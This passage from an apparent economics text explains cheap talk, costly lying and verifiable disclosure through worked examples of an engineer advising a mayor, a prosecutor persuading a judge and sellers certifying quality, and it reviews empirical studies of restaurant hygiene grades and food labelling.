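Before the engineer learns the state, he and the mayor rank the three equilibria the same way. The mayor's beliefs are right on average, so she spends 0.5 on average in all three, and his bias gets him no extra money. His expected loss is hers plus the constant b², so he can reduce it only by helping her make better decisions.

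Once he knows the state, he may disagree. If the city needs 0.45, he wants to spend 0.5, which is what the mayor would spend if she ignored him. In the equilibrium with three intervals, she spends 0.3.

Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the finest partition. The usual methods of ruling out equilibria do not help here, because they restrict what a receiver may believe after an unexpected message. An engineer can babble by choosing at random among all possible messages, so that no message is unexpected.

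The economist Joseph Farrell proposed a test of equilibria that uses the ordinary meaning of words. Suppose the mayor ignores the engineer and spends 0.5, and he says, "We need less than 0.267." If she believed him, she would spend 0.133. He prefers that to 0.5 exactly when the state is below 0.267, so she has reason to believe him, and babbling fails the test. The three-interval equilibrium also fails. If the engineer says "We need more than 0.756" and is believed, spending rises from 0.733 to 0.878, and he gains from this exactly when his statement is true. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) point out in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* that Farrell's test rejects every equilibrium of a Crawford-Sobel game in which talk can affect the decision at all.

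A weaker test by Ying Chen, Navin Kartik and Joel Sobel does select the finest partition. It requires only that the engineer not want to reveal the state when the city needs nothing. In that state he wants the city to spend 0.05, but if he revealed it, the city would spend nothing, which is 0.05 below his ideal. With three intervals the city spends 0.067, which is closer to his ideal, so he doesn't want to reveal the state. With two intervals it spends 0.2, and under babbling 0.5, so in both cases he would rather reveal it. A mayor would plausibly believe an engineer who says the city needs no money, although under babbling he would also prefer to say this when the city needed a little.

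### The prosecutor who can only talk

In this version of the courtroom example, the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and, like the engineer, can say whatever he likes. The judge still starts with a probability of guilt of 0.3 and convicts if it reaches 0.5.

In any equilibrium, let c be the highest probability of conviction that any message leads to. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so he only sends messages that give him c. If c were above 0, the judge would convict with positive probability after each message he sends, so her posterior probability of guilt would be at least 0.5 each time. But her posteriors must average to the prior of 0.3, so they can't all be at least 0.5. So c is 0, and the prosecutor gets no convictions.

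The prosecutor's messages may still carry some information. For example, one might leave the judge thinking the probability of guilt is 0.4, and another might leave her thinking it is 0.2. She acquits after both, so he doesn't mind which he sends.

The engineer does better because he doesn't always want more money. If the city needs 0.05, he would rather get 0.067 than 0.3, so the mayor can believe a modest request. The judge would believe a prosecutor who cared enough about justice. Suppose, as before, that the prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction plus ρ for a correct verdict. When the defendant is innocent, a conviction gives him 1 and an acquittal gives him ρ. If ρ is above 1, he wants the verdict to be right, so he tells the truth and the judge believes him. If ρ is below 1, he wants a conviction even when the defendant is innocent, so the judge doesn't believe him and never convicts. A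 prosecutor who can commit also switches to full disclosure at ρ = 1, so the power to commit helps him only when ρ is below 1.

### Advisers whose payoff ignores the facts

Like the prosecutor, a salesman on commission and a lawyer trying to win want the same thing whatever the truth is. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020) show in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* that talk can still help such a sender when the receiver has more than two actions.

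In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker who can pass reform 1, pass reform 2 or keep the status quo. One reform is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The lawmaker is willing to pass a reform only if it has at least a 3/4 probability of being good. The think tank gets a payoff of 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from the status quo. Without advice, the lawmaker keeps the status quo.

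If the lawmaker trusted the think tank completely, the think tank would always recommend reform 2. It becomes believable by making that recommendation, its favourite, less reliable. It recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when reform 1 is good. After this recommendation, the probability that reform 2 is good is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4. The lawmaker is then indifferent about passing it and does so half the time, so the recommendation is worth 2 × 1/2 = 1 to the think tank. The think tank recommends reform 1 only when reform 1 is good, so the lawmaker always passes it, which is also worth 1. Since both messages are worth the same, the think tank has no reason to prefer either, and it gets 1 instead of 0. If it could commit to the same rule, the lawmaker could follow its advice every time, and the think tank would get 5/3.

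Lipnowski and Ravid show that the most a sender can get from cheap talk depends on the worst message in a disclosure rule. Suppose that every message in some rule, even a rule he couldn't credibly follow, would give the sender at least s, and that s is at least what he gets with no information. Then some cheap-talk equilibrium gives him s, because he can make any message that would give him more than s less informative until it gives him only s. He can't similarly fix a message that gives him too little. Full honesty gives the think tank at least 1, and no rule can make the lawmaker more confident in reform 2 after every message than she was at the start, so 1 is the most it can get. Every rule available to the prosecutor includes a message that leaves the judge's belief in guilt at 0.3 or below, where she acquits, so the most he can get is 0.

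Graphically, a committed sender can join any two points on his payoff curve with a straight line. Under cheap talk, he can use only horizontal lines, because all his messages must be worth the same to him. Horizontal lines can fill in a valley in the curve but cannot build a slope up to a step. The think tank's curve has a valley, because the lawmaker keeps the status quo only when she is unsure which reform is good. The prosecutor's curve is a single step up, so it has no valley to fill. Lipnowski and Ravid call the filled-in curve the *quasiconcave envelope*. The value of commitment is the vertical distance between this envelope and the concave closure. With finitely many states and actions, for almost every prior, either cheap talk already gives the sender his best possible outcome or commitment would make him strictly better off.

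By the same logic, the prosecutor can succeed with talk alone if there are two suspects. Suppose the culprit is A with probability 0.3, B with probability 0.3 and somebody else with probability 0.4. The judge can convict one suspect or neither, and the prosecutor doesn't care which suspect she convicts. He names the guilty suspect if there is one, and otherwise tosses a coin to choose which to name. A suspect he names is guilty with probability 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6, so the judge convicts in every trial. She also gains, because she is right in 60 percent of trials, compared with 40 percent if she always acquitted both. In a similar example from Wolitzky, a shop that can sell a customer one of two products raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 by telling her truthfully which one suits her better.

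These equilibria look fragile to me because the sender must base his message on the truth even though he gains nothing by doing so. If the prosecutor had even a slight grudge against A, he would always name A. A judge who knew about the grudge could offset it by convicting A slightly less often, as the lawmaker does with reform 2. If she didn't know which suspect he disliked, she couldn't offset it, and she would learn about his grudge from his choice instead of about the crime. Wolitzky raises this objection in general terms. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) cites a proof by Diehl and Kuzmics that, in a related model, no informative equilibrium survives when the receiver is uncertain about the sender's preferences in this way.

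### Messages that may go missing

Both players can gain if messages sometimes get lost. Blume, Lai and Lim explain this with a game based on an idea of the economist Roger Myerson. We can retell it as a story about promotion, in which half of a firm's workers are good and half are poor. The employer can promote a worker, dismiss him or leave him in his job.

| | Promote | Dismiss | Leave in job |
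|---|---|---|---|
| Good worker's payoff | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Employer's payoff if he is good | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Poor worker's payoff | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Employer's payoff if he is poor | 0 | 3 | 2 |

If only good workers applied for promotion, the employer would dismiss everyone who did not apply. Poor workers would then apply too, to avoid dismissal. Applications would no longer distinguish good workers from poor ones, so the employer would keep everyone in their current jobs.

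Suppose instead that half of all applications get lost in the post. If only good workers apply, a worker she doesn't hear from is poor with probability 2/3. Dismissing him gives her 3 × 2/3 = 2, the same as leaving him in his job, so she may as well leave him. Poor workers now have no reason to apply, and good workers gain by applying. Half of the good workers win promotion, and nobody is worse off than before.

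Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, find the same effect in Crawford and Sobel's model. Suppose the engineer's bias is 0.1. Without noise, he can use two intervals and the mayor's loss is 0.0308. Now suppose one in every 126 of his notes goes missing. He sends nothing if the city needs less than 0.04, one note if it needs between 0.04 and 0.32, and a different note if it needs more. When the mayor hears nothing, either the city needs very little or the note was lost, so she spends 0.1 instead of 0.02, the midpoint of the lowest interval. Because the engineer wants more than the city needs, this extra spending gives him less reason to exaggerate when the need is small. The third interval reduces the mayor's loss by more than the missing notes increase it, and her loss falls to 0.0300. No neutral mediator passing messages between them could reduce it further.

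The gain is small here, but when the bias is between 1/4 and 1/2, noise allows communication that would otherwise be impossible. Blume and colleagues show that a little noise helps at almost every bias below 1/2, with exceptions such as 1/8. Noise does not help the single-suspect prosecutor. Whatever he knows, he still sends the message most likely to produce a conviction, so the judge still acquits everybody.

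### When lying has a price

Lying usually has some cost to the speaker, who may face a fine, have to work to fabricate the claim or suffer a troubled conscience. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to Crawford and Sobel's model a cost that rises with the size of the lie. In the equilibria it studies, almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver discounts the claims accordingly. A sender who told the truth would do worse, because the receiver would discount his claim too. Senders with low states make distinct claims, so the receiver can infer the truth. Those with high states run out of room to exaggerate and pool on the highest claims. Senders are nearly honest when lying costs are very high, but exaggerate extremely and pool a great deal when the costs are very low.

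Suppose the prosecutor gains 1 from a conviction and loses k if he calls an innocent defendant guilty or a guilty one innocent. If k is above 1, he never gains by lying, so he tells the truth and the judge convicts the 30 guilty defendants in every 100. If k is below 1, he would lie about every innocent defendant if the judge always believed him. In equilibrium, he lies about 3 in 7 of them, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting when he says "guilty". She then convicts with probability k, so his expected gain from lying equals the k he loses by it.

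With k at 0.5, the judge convicts 30 defendants in 100, 15 of them innocent. Her verdicts are right in 70 trials, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. So a small penalty for lying wins the prosecutor some convictions, but the judge becomes no more accurate until the penalty reaches the value of a conviction to the prosecutor.

Many professionals combine cheap talk with a report that is costly to distort. For example, a stock analyst gives a "buy", "hold" or "sell" recommendation along with a price target, and has to defend the target against a valuation model that clients cannot see. Bertomeu (2026) analyses this combination in *Private Languages*. The recommendation indicates roughly how good the stock is, and the price target adds detail within that category. In a worked example with a moderately biased adviser, both sides do better with the two together than with either alone.

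When the bias is small enough, both sides do better with the label alone. The labels are already so narrow that a number adds little information. But adding one makes the higher of two neighbouring labels more attractive to the analyst, so the labels have to be wider for him to report honestly, and this loss of precision outweighs the benefit of the number.

Bertomeu also finds that the client can learn more from the number when the cost of distorting it is tiny than when it is large. As the cost approaches zero, there are equilibria in which the client learns almost everything. In these equilibria, analysts exaggerate so much, and by such different amounts in different states, that the quirks of their private models hardly affect the number. At a cost of exactly zero, the number is cheap talk again. The client learns this much only if the players settle on one of these equilibria. Such an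 equilibrium can also be costly for the analyst, because the total cost of exaggerating does not vanish along with the cost of a given distortion.

### Second opinions and repeated advice

A second adviser can help even if he is just as biased as the first. Suppose two prosecutors both know whether the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts only if both say "guilty". If both are honest, the judge convicts exactly the 30 guilty defendants, and neither prosecutor can gain by lying alone about an innocent one, because she acquits when they disagree. This works only if the prosecutors don't collude, since they would both gain by agreeing to call everyone guilty.

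Repeated dealings can also make talk more useful. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), an adviser and a decision-maker who meet many times reach a compromise. Either he gives honest advice and she does not fully exploit it, or he exaggerates and she partly goes along with it. The model assumes that after each round each can essentially see the other's whole strategy, including what the adviser would have said in other states, which few mayors would know about their engineers.

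### What people do in the laboratory

The theory assumes that the two players understand each other's messages. Andreas Blume and three colleagues tested this in a 1998 experiment, which Blume, Lai and Lim describe in their survey. Senders and receivers had the same interests, but the only messages were the letters A and B, which had no agreed meaning. In the first round, receivers chose the right action 48 percent of the time, no better than guessing. By the twentieth round, they did so 95 percent of the time. Seeing how earlier senders had used the letters was enough for the players to develop a shared code.

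When interests conflict, people tend to communicate more than the theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2006), Hongbin Cai and Joseph Tao-Yi Wang had students play a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. As predicted, senders conveyed less when their bias was larger. But senders revealed more about the state, and receivers relied more on their messages, than they would have in the most informative equilibrium.

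Blume, Lai and Lim call over-communication a persistent theme of experiments with one sender and one receiver. It also appears in games with incentives like those in the promotion story, where in theory good workers cannot set themselves apart unless some messages get lost. Laboratory senders in the good worker's position kept identifying themselves successfully even though every message arrived.

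One explanation is that many people dislike lying, even when they face no penalty for it. Kartik cites experiments that support this, and his model shows how such a dislike would make messages more informative. Another explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. A naive mayor believes the engineer's figure. An engineer who expects this adds 0.05 to the true amount, and a mayor who expects that subtracts 0.05. In equilibrium this reasoning has no end, and precise figures lose their meaning. But if players stop after one or two steps, a precise figure still reveals nearly everything to a mayor who correctly guesses how many steps the engineer has taken. Cai and Wang found that a model of this kind fitted much of their data.

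The two explanations have different implications for receivers. A mayor who trusts an honest engineer loses nothing, while one who trusts a strategic engineer makes the decision he wants. The second mayor may still do well if his bias is small. If he adds 0.05 and she believes him, her loss is at most 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 in the best equilibrium. If his bias is 0.4 and he can claim any amount up to 1, her loss from believing him is 0.117, which is more than the 0.083 she would lose by ignoring him.

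## The seller who can prove quality or stay silent

A seller with a laboratory certificate can use it to prove her product's quality, or she can withhold it. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that a buyer who sees no certificate should assume the product is of the lowest quality. If sellers know that buyers will assume this, all but those with the lowest-quality products have a reason to show their certificates.

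### Why silence unravels

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 10, each equally likely. The seller knows the quality and holds a certificate that states it. He can show the certificate or withhold it, but he cannot alter it. Buyers compete for the product, so its price equals the quality they expect.

If no seller showed a certificate, every product would sell for 5.5. A seller with quality 6 would then rather show his certificate and get 6, and sellers with higher quality would show theirs too. Once they do, the products sold without certificates are those of quality 1 to 5, which are worth 3 on average, so the sellers with 4 and 5 also want to show their certificates.

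| Silent qualities | Price of a silent product | Sellers who would rather show proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 6 to 10 |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | none |

Economists call this chain of reasoning *unraveling*. It need not take any time, because a buyer can work through all the steps before she meets a seller. A shorter proof considers any group of silent sellers with different qualities. The best one is above the group's average, so he gains by showing his certificate. So in equilibrium, only sellers of the lowest quality can stay silent.

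Vague proof does not help the seller either. If a seller whose product has quality 7 proves only that it is at least 5, a buyer can assume the lowest quality the evidence allows and pay 5, so the seller does better by proving 7.

The average price is 5.5 whether or not sellers show their certificates. Certificates raise the price for sellers with qualities from 6 to 10 and lower it for the rest. The seller with quality 5 would be better off if certificates did not exist, but once they do, he has to show his.

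### What the argument takes for granted

The seller must know his quality and have proof of it, and the buyer must know that he does. Showing the proof must be free. The buyer must understand the proof and be sure it is genuine. Every seller must want her to think his quality is higher. She must notice when a seller is silent and draw the right conclusion, and the seller must expect her to do so.

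The assumption that everybody wants to look as good as possible fails in many ordinary dealings. Suppose a shop sets a price for each customer, and a customer can prove how much a product is worth to her. It is worth 1 to 60 percent of customers and 2 to the rest. If they all stay silent, the shop earns an average of 1 per customer by charging 1 and 0.8 by charging 2, so it charges 1. A customer with the higher value would be charged 2 if she proved it, so she saves 1 by staying silent.

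In another equilibrium, the shop charges 2 to anyone who shows no proof. Customers with the lower value then prove it, and the shop learns every customer's value. So in this example there can be full disclosure or none. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) finds a wide range of outcomes, including partial disclosure, when senders may prefer to blend in with other types. In the games it studies, equilibrium payoffs can come close to any pair the players could get if the sender committed to a disclosure rule in advance.

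### The prosecutor with proof

Suppose the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty and always has proof either way, which he may withhold. As before, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if she believes the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor shows the proof and the judge convicts. If he shows nothing, she concludes that the defendant is innocent and acquits. She therefore convicts 30 defendants in 100, all of them guilty.

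The prosecutor cannot get a conviction by staying silent. If silence ever led to conviction, he would stay silent about all 70 innocent defendants. He could also stay silent about at most 30 guilty defendants, so the probability of guilt after silence would be at most 0.3, and the judge would acquit.

The prosecutor has therefore gained nothing from being able to withhold evidence, since he would also get 30 convictions if a law made him hand over everything. Being unable to forge evidence does gain him 30 convictions, because a prosecutor who can say anything gets none. (He could get 60 if he could also commit in advance to when he would stay silent.) Kartik's model of lying costs connects the two cases, since lying carries no penalty in cheap talk and a prohibitive one when evidence cannot be forged.

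### When the sender may have nothing to show

A seller may have no certificate because his product was never tested. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed a sender who may have no evidence and cannot prove that he has none. In that case, a seller with a bad result can stay silent, and buyers cannot tell him from a seller with no result.

Let quality be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and suppose that half of sellers have proof. Those who have it show it if their quality is at least τ and hide it otherwise. The silent sellers then consist of the half without proof, whose average quality is 0.5, and a share 0.5τ who are hiding proof, whose average quality is 0.5τ. The price of a silent product is

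(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5τ × 0.5τ) / (0.5 + 0.5τ) = (1 + τ²) / (2(1 + τ)).

A seller whose quality is exactly τ must be indifferent between showing his proof, which earns him τ, and staying silent. Setting the price after silence equal to τ gives τ² + 2τ − 1 = 0, so τ = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

Unraveling starts here as it did before, but it soon stops. If nobody showed proof, every product would sell for 0.5. Once the sellers who can prove a quality above 0.5 do so, the price of a silent seller's product falls to 0.417, and after one more step it is already close to 0.414. It cannot fall much further because the sellers without proof, whose quality averages 0.5, are also silent. In equilibrium, about 29 sellers in 100 show proof, 21 hide it and 50 have none. Buyers cannot tell the 50 from the 21, so the 50 get only 0.414 for products worth 0.5 on average.

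Even a small chance that the seller has no proof lets some bad sellers stay silent. If a share u of sellers has no proof, the same calculation gives τ = √u / (1 + √u). When u is 10 percent, sellers with quality below 0.24 hide their results, and when u is only 1 percent, those below 0.09 still do. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that unraveling also fails in later models where the sender may have many pieces of evidence and the receiver does not know how many.

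A prosecutor can make use of the same doubt if the judge is inclined to convict. Suppose that 60 percent of defendants are guilty, so she would convict without any evidence. The prosecutor has proof of the truth with probability h, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. He shows proof of guilt and hides proof of innocence. When he is silent, the judge's probability of guilt is

0.6(1 − h) / (0.6(1 − h) + 0.4).

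This is at least 0.5 if h is at most 1/3. When h is 1/3, she convicts all 100 defendants, including 13 whose innocence the prosecutor could have proved.

If the prosecutor has proof slightly more often than that, the judge acquits whenever the prosecutor is silent. He then wins only the cases where he can prove guilt, so his convictions fall from 100 to about 20. Better access to evidence can therefore hurt him badly. With the usual prior of 0.3, the doubt never helps him, because silence cannot raise the judge's belief above 0.3.

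The calculation assumes that the prosecutor always shows proof of guilt when he has it. If he withheld that proof too, the judge would learn nothing from his silence, and she would convict everybody no matter how often he had proof. Fréchette and colleagues rule out such equilibria by assuming that a sender with good news is as forthcoming as possible when doing so doesn't lower his payoff.

A duty to hand over proof of innocence can help both the prosecutor and the judge. Suppose h is 1/2. Without the duty, the judge convicts 30 defendants and gets 70 verdicts right. With it, she knows that a silent prosecutor has no proof, so her belief that the defendant is guilty stays at 0.6 and she convicts. She acquits only the 20 defendants whom the prosecutor has to clear. Convictions and correct verdicts both rise to 80, though 20 of the people she convicts are innocent.

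The receiver's uncertainty about the evidence matters, not just the sender's freedom to hide it. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who can privately run extra tests and hide the results. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most three tests, he can run three meaningless ones and show her all the results, so that she knows he has hidden nothing.

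### When proof costs something

To prove his claim, a seller may have to pay a laboratory to verify it or reveal information useful to his rivals. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 studied disclosure with drawbacks like these.

Suppose again that every seller has proof, with quality uniform between 0 and 1, but showing the proof costs c. If sellers below τ stay silent, their average quality is τ/2, so that is the price they get. The seller at τ is indifferent between showing proof and staying silent when τ − c = τ/2, so τ = 2c. With a cost of 0.1, sellers below 0.2 stay silent and their products sell for 0.1. With a cost of 0.5 or more, practically nobody shows proof.

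Sellers as a group lose the money they spend on proof, because their products sell for 0.5 on average with or without disclosure. When c is 0.1, four fifths of sellers pay it, so the average seller keeps 0.42. Similarly, Spence's workers paid for schooling that only showed employers how productive they already were.

A disclosure cost does not always stop unraveling. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that everyone may still disclose when very bad outcomes are common enough. The best silent seller discloses if the gap between his quality and the silent group's average is larger than the cost. If some sellers are always far worse than he is, that gap can stay larger than the cost however many others have already disclosed.

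The gap can also shrink to nothing, as in *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026), where the sender can prove how recent his information is. When the thing he observed tends to drift back towards its average, an old observation is worth barely more than a slightly older one, so any positive cost prevents full disclosure. Senders with fresh information certify its age, while those with stale information stay silent.

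Bertomeu and colleagues treat missing evidence as evidence that would be infinitely costly to show, which puts Dye's and Verrecchia's models into one framework. Only the sender knows his disclosure cost. They estimate this model on managers' forecasts of company earnings, which include a good deal of bad news that a single known cost would not explain. Their estimates suggest disclosure costs are high on average and differ widely between firms.

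### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

Restaurants in Los Angeles County provide a rare comparison of voluntary and compulsory disclosure. In late 1997 a television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens in Los Angeles, and the county responded by introducing hygiene grade cards. From January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county made restaurants display the card at once. Others took months to require it, and until then each restaurant could choose whether to display its card.

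*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared the inspection scores and revenue of 13,544 restaurants before and after the change.

| | Compulsory display | Voluntary display |
|---|---|---|
| Change in hygiene score | +5.3% | +3.9% |
| Change in revenue, A-grade restaurants | +5.7% | +3.3% |
| Change in revenue, B-grade restaurants | +0.7% | not significantly different from A |
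| Change in revenue, C-grade restaurants | −1% | not significantly different from A |

Scores rose almost as much where display was voluntary as where it was compulsory, which we would expect if restaurants felt they had to display their grade cards anyway. But restaurants may also have been preparing for display to become compulsory, and Jin and Leslie do not consider the result strong evidence for or against unraveling.

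The revenue figures are evidence against it, because where display was voluntary, a B or C did not reduce a restaurant's revenue noticeably compared with an A. Jin and Leslie suggest that news reports led diners to believe that every graded restaurant had to display its card. A diner who saw no card would assume that the restaurant had not been inspected yet, so a restaurant with a B could hide its card and be taken for a likely A. This is Dye's mechanism, except that diners also overestimated how many restaurants had no grade to show.

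The cards also put pressure on the inspectors who issued them. After the cards were introduced, a noticeably large number of restaurants scored exactly 90, the lowest score for an A. Jin and Leslie think inspectors were overlooking occasional violations to help restaurants that had just missed an A. Some of the rise in scores may therefore reflect more lenient grading rather than cleaner kitchens.

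To check whether hygiene had improved, they looked at hospital admissions and estimated that compulsory grade cards had reduced admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent. This became the study's most influential result. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) shows that the data don't support it. A large salmonella outbreak had struck southern California a few years earlier and was subsiding when grading began. In 1998 reported salmonella cases fell by about 20 percent in Los Angeles, but by 41 percent in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the rest of southern California, they found a similar "effect", even though those counties had not introduced the policy.

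In a reply published in 2019, Jin and Leslie maintain that illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of the state. They report that the fall is clear when Los Angeles is compared with central and northern California, but insignificant when it is compared with the rest of southern California. The southern comparison seems more informative because the outbreak was in southern California. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue.

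### A county where the best restaurants kept quiet

Maricopa County, Arizona, introduced voluntary grades in October 2011. Before each routine inspection, the inspector asks the manager whether the county may post the grade online. If the manager refuses, the website shows "not participating" instead, so nobody can mistake a refusal for a missing inspection, which was possible in Los Angeles.

Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, collected the results of about 65,000 inspections under this system. Managers agreed to a posted grade in only 58 percent of them. They agreed most often at restaurants that earned an A, less often at those that earned a B, and least often at those that earned a C or D. Yet 49 percent of the restaurants that refused would have earned an A.

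Among restaurants with an A, the cleanest were less likely to participate than those that only just qualified. A restaurants with better customer reviews and better inspection records were also more likely to refuse. Bederson and colleagues call this *countersignaling*. A restaurant with an excellent reputation can safely say nothing, and its silence sets it apart from mediocre restaurants that are eager to prove themselves. They cite a study by Rick Harbaugh and Theodore To that found that economics professors avoid calling themselves "Doctor" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings.

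A simpler explanation is that a restaurant with loyal customers has little to gain from a grade, so even the small effort of deciding may deter its manager. Bederson and colleagues find that some alternative explanations account for part of the variation, but the pattern among A restaurants persists when they allow for them.

Maricopa also differs from the simple model in two ways that make silence less damaging. Managers decide whether to participate before the inspection, so they can only guess which grade they will get. And the county publishes the list of violations either way, so a determined customer can click through to it and calculate the missing grade.

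### Salad dressing, and players who trust silence

Nutrition labels on American food were mostly voluntary until the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 led to compulsory ones. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, Mathios (2000) used supermarket scanner data to compare salad dressing sales before and after the change. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one, but most of the fattier dressings did not.

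Producers with good news disclosed it, as the theory predicts, but fewer producers disclosed than it implies. Mathios found large differences in fat content among the unlabelled dressings, so producers of the less fatty ones should have had a reason to label them. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost a significant share of their sales.

The lost sales show that some shoppers had underestimated how fatty these dressings were, but those shoppers may still have reasoned well. If labelling costs had kept some moderately fatty dressings unlabelled, a rational shopper would have assumed that every unlabelled bottle had the average fat content of the unlabelled group. The fattiest ones would then have lost customers once she could tell them apart. But labels were cheap, so costs probably don't explain all of the silence.

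A laboratory experiment can test receivers' reasoning directly by removing costs and missing evidence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple disclosure game and asked both sides what they expected. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. They withheld more when they expected receivers to be lenient about silence, and their expectations were right on average. Many receivers stated beliefs that were too favourable to silent senders, and acted on them.

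The scale from 1 to 10 shows how such trust stops the unraveling. Suppose buyers pay 3.5 for any product without a certificate. Sellers with qualities from 1 to 3 then stay silent, and their products are worth 2 on average, so buyers overpay by 1.5. If buyers find this out and lower their price to 2, the seller with quality 3 shows his certificate, and the unraveling resumes. Jin and colleagues found that receivers were not sceptical enough when they did not get repeated feedback. Salad dressing buyers get very little feedback, since they are unlikely to learn how much fat was in an unlabelled bottle.

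Senders in cheap-talk experiments tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Fréchette and colleagues, reviewing earlier experiments, note that senders with verifiable evidence typically reveal less than it predicts. Receivers are too trusting in both kinds of game, but when evidence is verifiable, their mistake is being too little skeptical of a sender who stays silent.

### Requiring disclosure

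If unraveling were complete, a law requiring disclosure would affect only the worst sellers, whose quality buyers would already know. The value of such a law therefore depends on why sellers stay silent.

When proof is costly and buyers are rational, a disclosure law can do harm. In the example with a cost of 0.1, the law would make the fifth of sellers who would otherwise stay silent pay for proof, leaving them all worse off. Buyers would gain nothing, because they would still pay what they expected to get. The law would be worthwhile only if it had benefits that the example leaves out, such as helping buyers choose the right product or pushing sellers to improve. The higher scores in Los Angeles suggest that sellers do improve, although lenient inspectors may account for part of the rise.

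The case for a law is stronger when buyers are too trusting. If they pay 3.5 for products worth 2 when the seller stays silent, compulsory certificates end the overpayment. The experiment by Jin and colleagues and the lost sales of fatty dressings both suggest that buyers can be too trusting. A milder remedy is to teach buyers to be suspicious of silence. A VoxEU article on the experiment recommends that policymakers help customers to understand "the sound of silence". Maricopa's "not participating" label does something similar, but many managers still refused to take part.

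The form of a notice also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports a field study in which the review site Yelp displayed San Francisco's hygiene scores. Customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. When Yelp added an alert for the worst restaurants, intentions to buy from them fell by a further 9 percent. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get another.

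When sellers may have no evidence, a duty to disclose is hard to enforce, because a regulator may be no better than a buyer at telling who is hiding something. Hygiene inspections avoid this problem because the county inspects every restaurant and so knows every result. Drug companies, by contrast, run their own trials. Dai and colleagues cite a review of 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to report results to the American authorities. Only 41 percent met the one-year deadline.

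## The prosecutor who cannot be held to the investigation

With commitment, the prosecutor gets 60 convictions in 100 trials. Without it, he gets none if he can say anything, and 30 if he holds proof that he can withhold but not forge. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* separates the commitment assumption into three parts: the judge knows which investigation the prosecutor ordered, the prosecutor discloses everything it finds, and he cannot misreport the results. Any of the three can fail while the others hold, and the conviction rate depends on which one fails.

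### The case for commitment

Kamenica and Gentzkow admit the assumption is strong but argue that it fits several real settings. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates the defendant's right to due process if he fails to disclose material evidence in the defendant's favour. A prosecutor who wants convictions will disclose the evidence against the defendant anyway, so the law and his own interest together make him report everything.

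The major medical journals consider a randomised trial only if its sponsor registered it publicly before enrolling any patients. Companies also submit the design of a drug trial to the American regulator in advance, and departing from the design invalidates the study. A school can publish a grading policy and stick to it. Other organisations bind themselves by contract, or keep to a procedure because their reputation depends on it.

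Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the sender need not disclose everything, as long as the receiver knows which investigation he ran and he cannot falsify its result. Suppose the judge knows that the prosecutor ordered the blood test, which matches all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. He shows her every match, because she convicts when she sees one. If he stayed silent she would acquit because, as in the game with proof, too few of the silent cases would involve a guilty defendant.

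The judge therefore takes silence to mean that the blood did not match, and the prosecutor gets 60 convictions with or without a duty to disclose. This is the same unraveling that forces sellers to show their certificates. It does not hurt the prosecutor here because the blood test is his only evidence. He never learns which of the 60 matching defendants are innocent, so he has no better evidence whose absence the judge would notice.

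A disclosure law matters more when the judge does not know that a test took place.

### What *Brady* leaves out

*Brady* covers only material evidence. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), the Supreme Court held that evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the outcome. The prosecutor himself has to judge before the trial whether evidence is material, and the defence may never have heard of it.

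In the courtroom example, the rule would cover any evidence of innocence, because the judge puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 after a match and even slight evidence of innocence would change her verdict. But a prosecutor whose other evidence puts the probability at 0.9 could withhold a result that weakly favours the defendant and argue that the judge would have convicted anyway.

The ruling also does not govern which tests to order. In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), the Supreme Court said that the police have no constitutional duty to perform any particular test. A prosecutor who orders the blood test has to hand over a result that clears the defendant, but he may skip the DNA test, and this freedom lets him win 30 convictions of innocent people. Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that *Brady* makes the prosecutor's control over the evidence more important. If an unexpected witness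 comes forward with evidence that helps the defendant, he has to disclose it, even though it spoils his plan.

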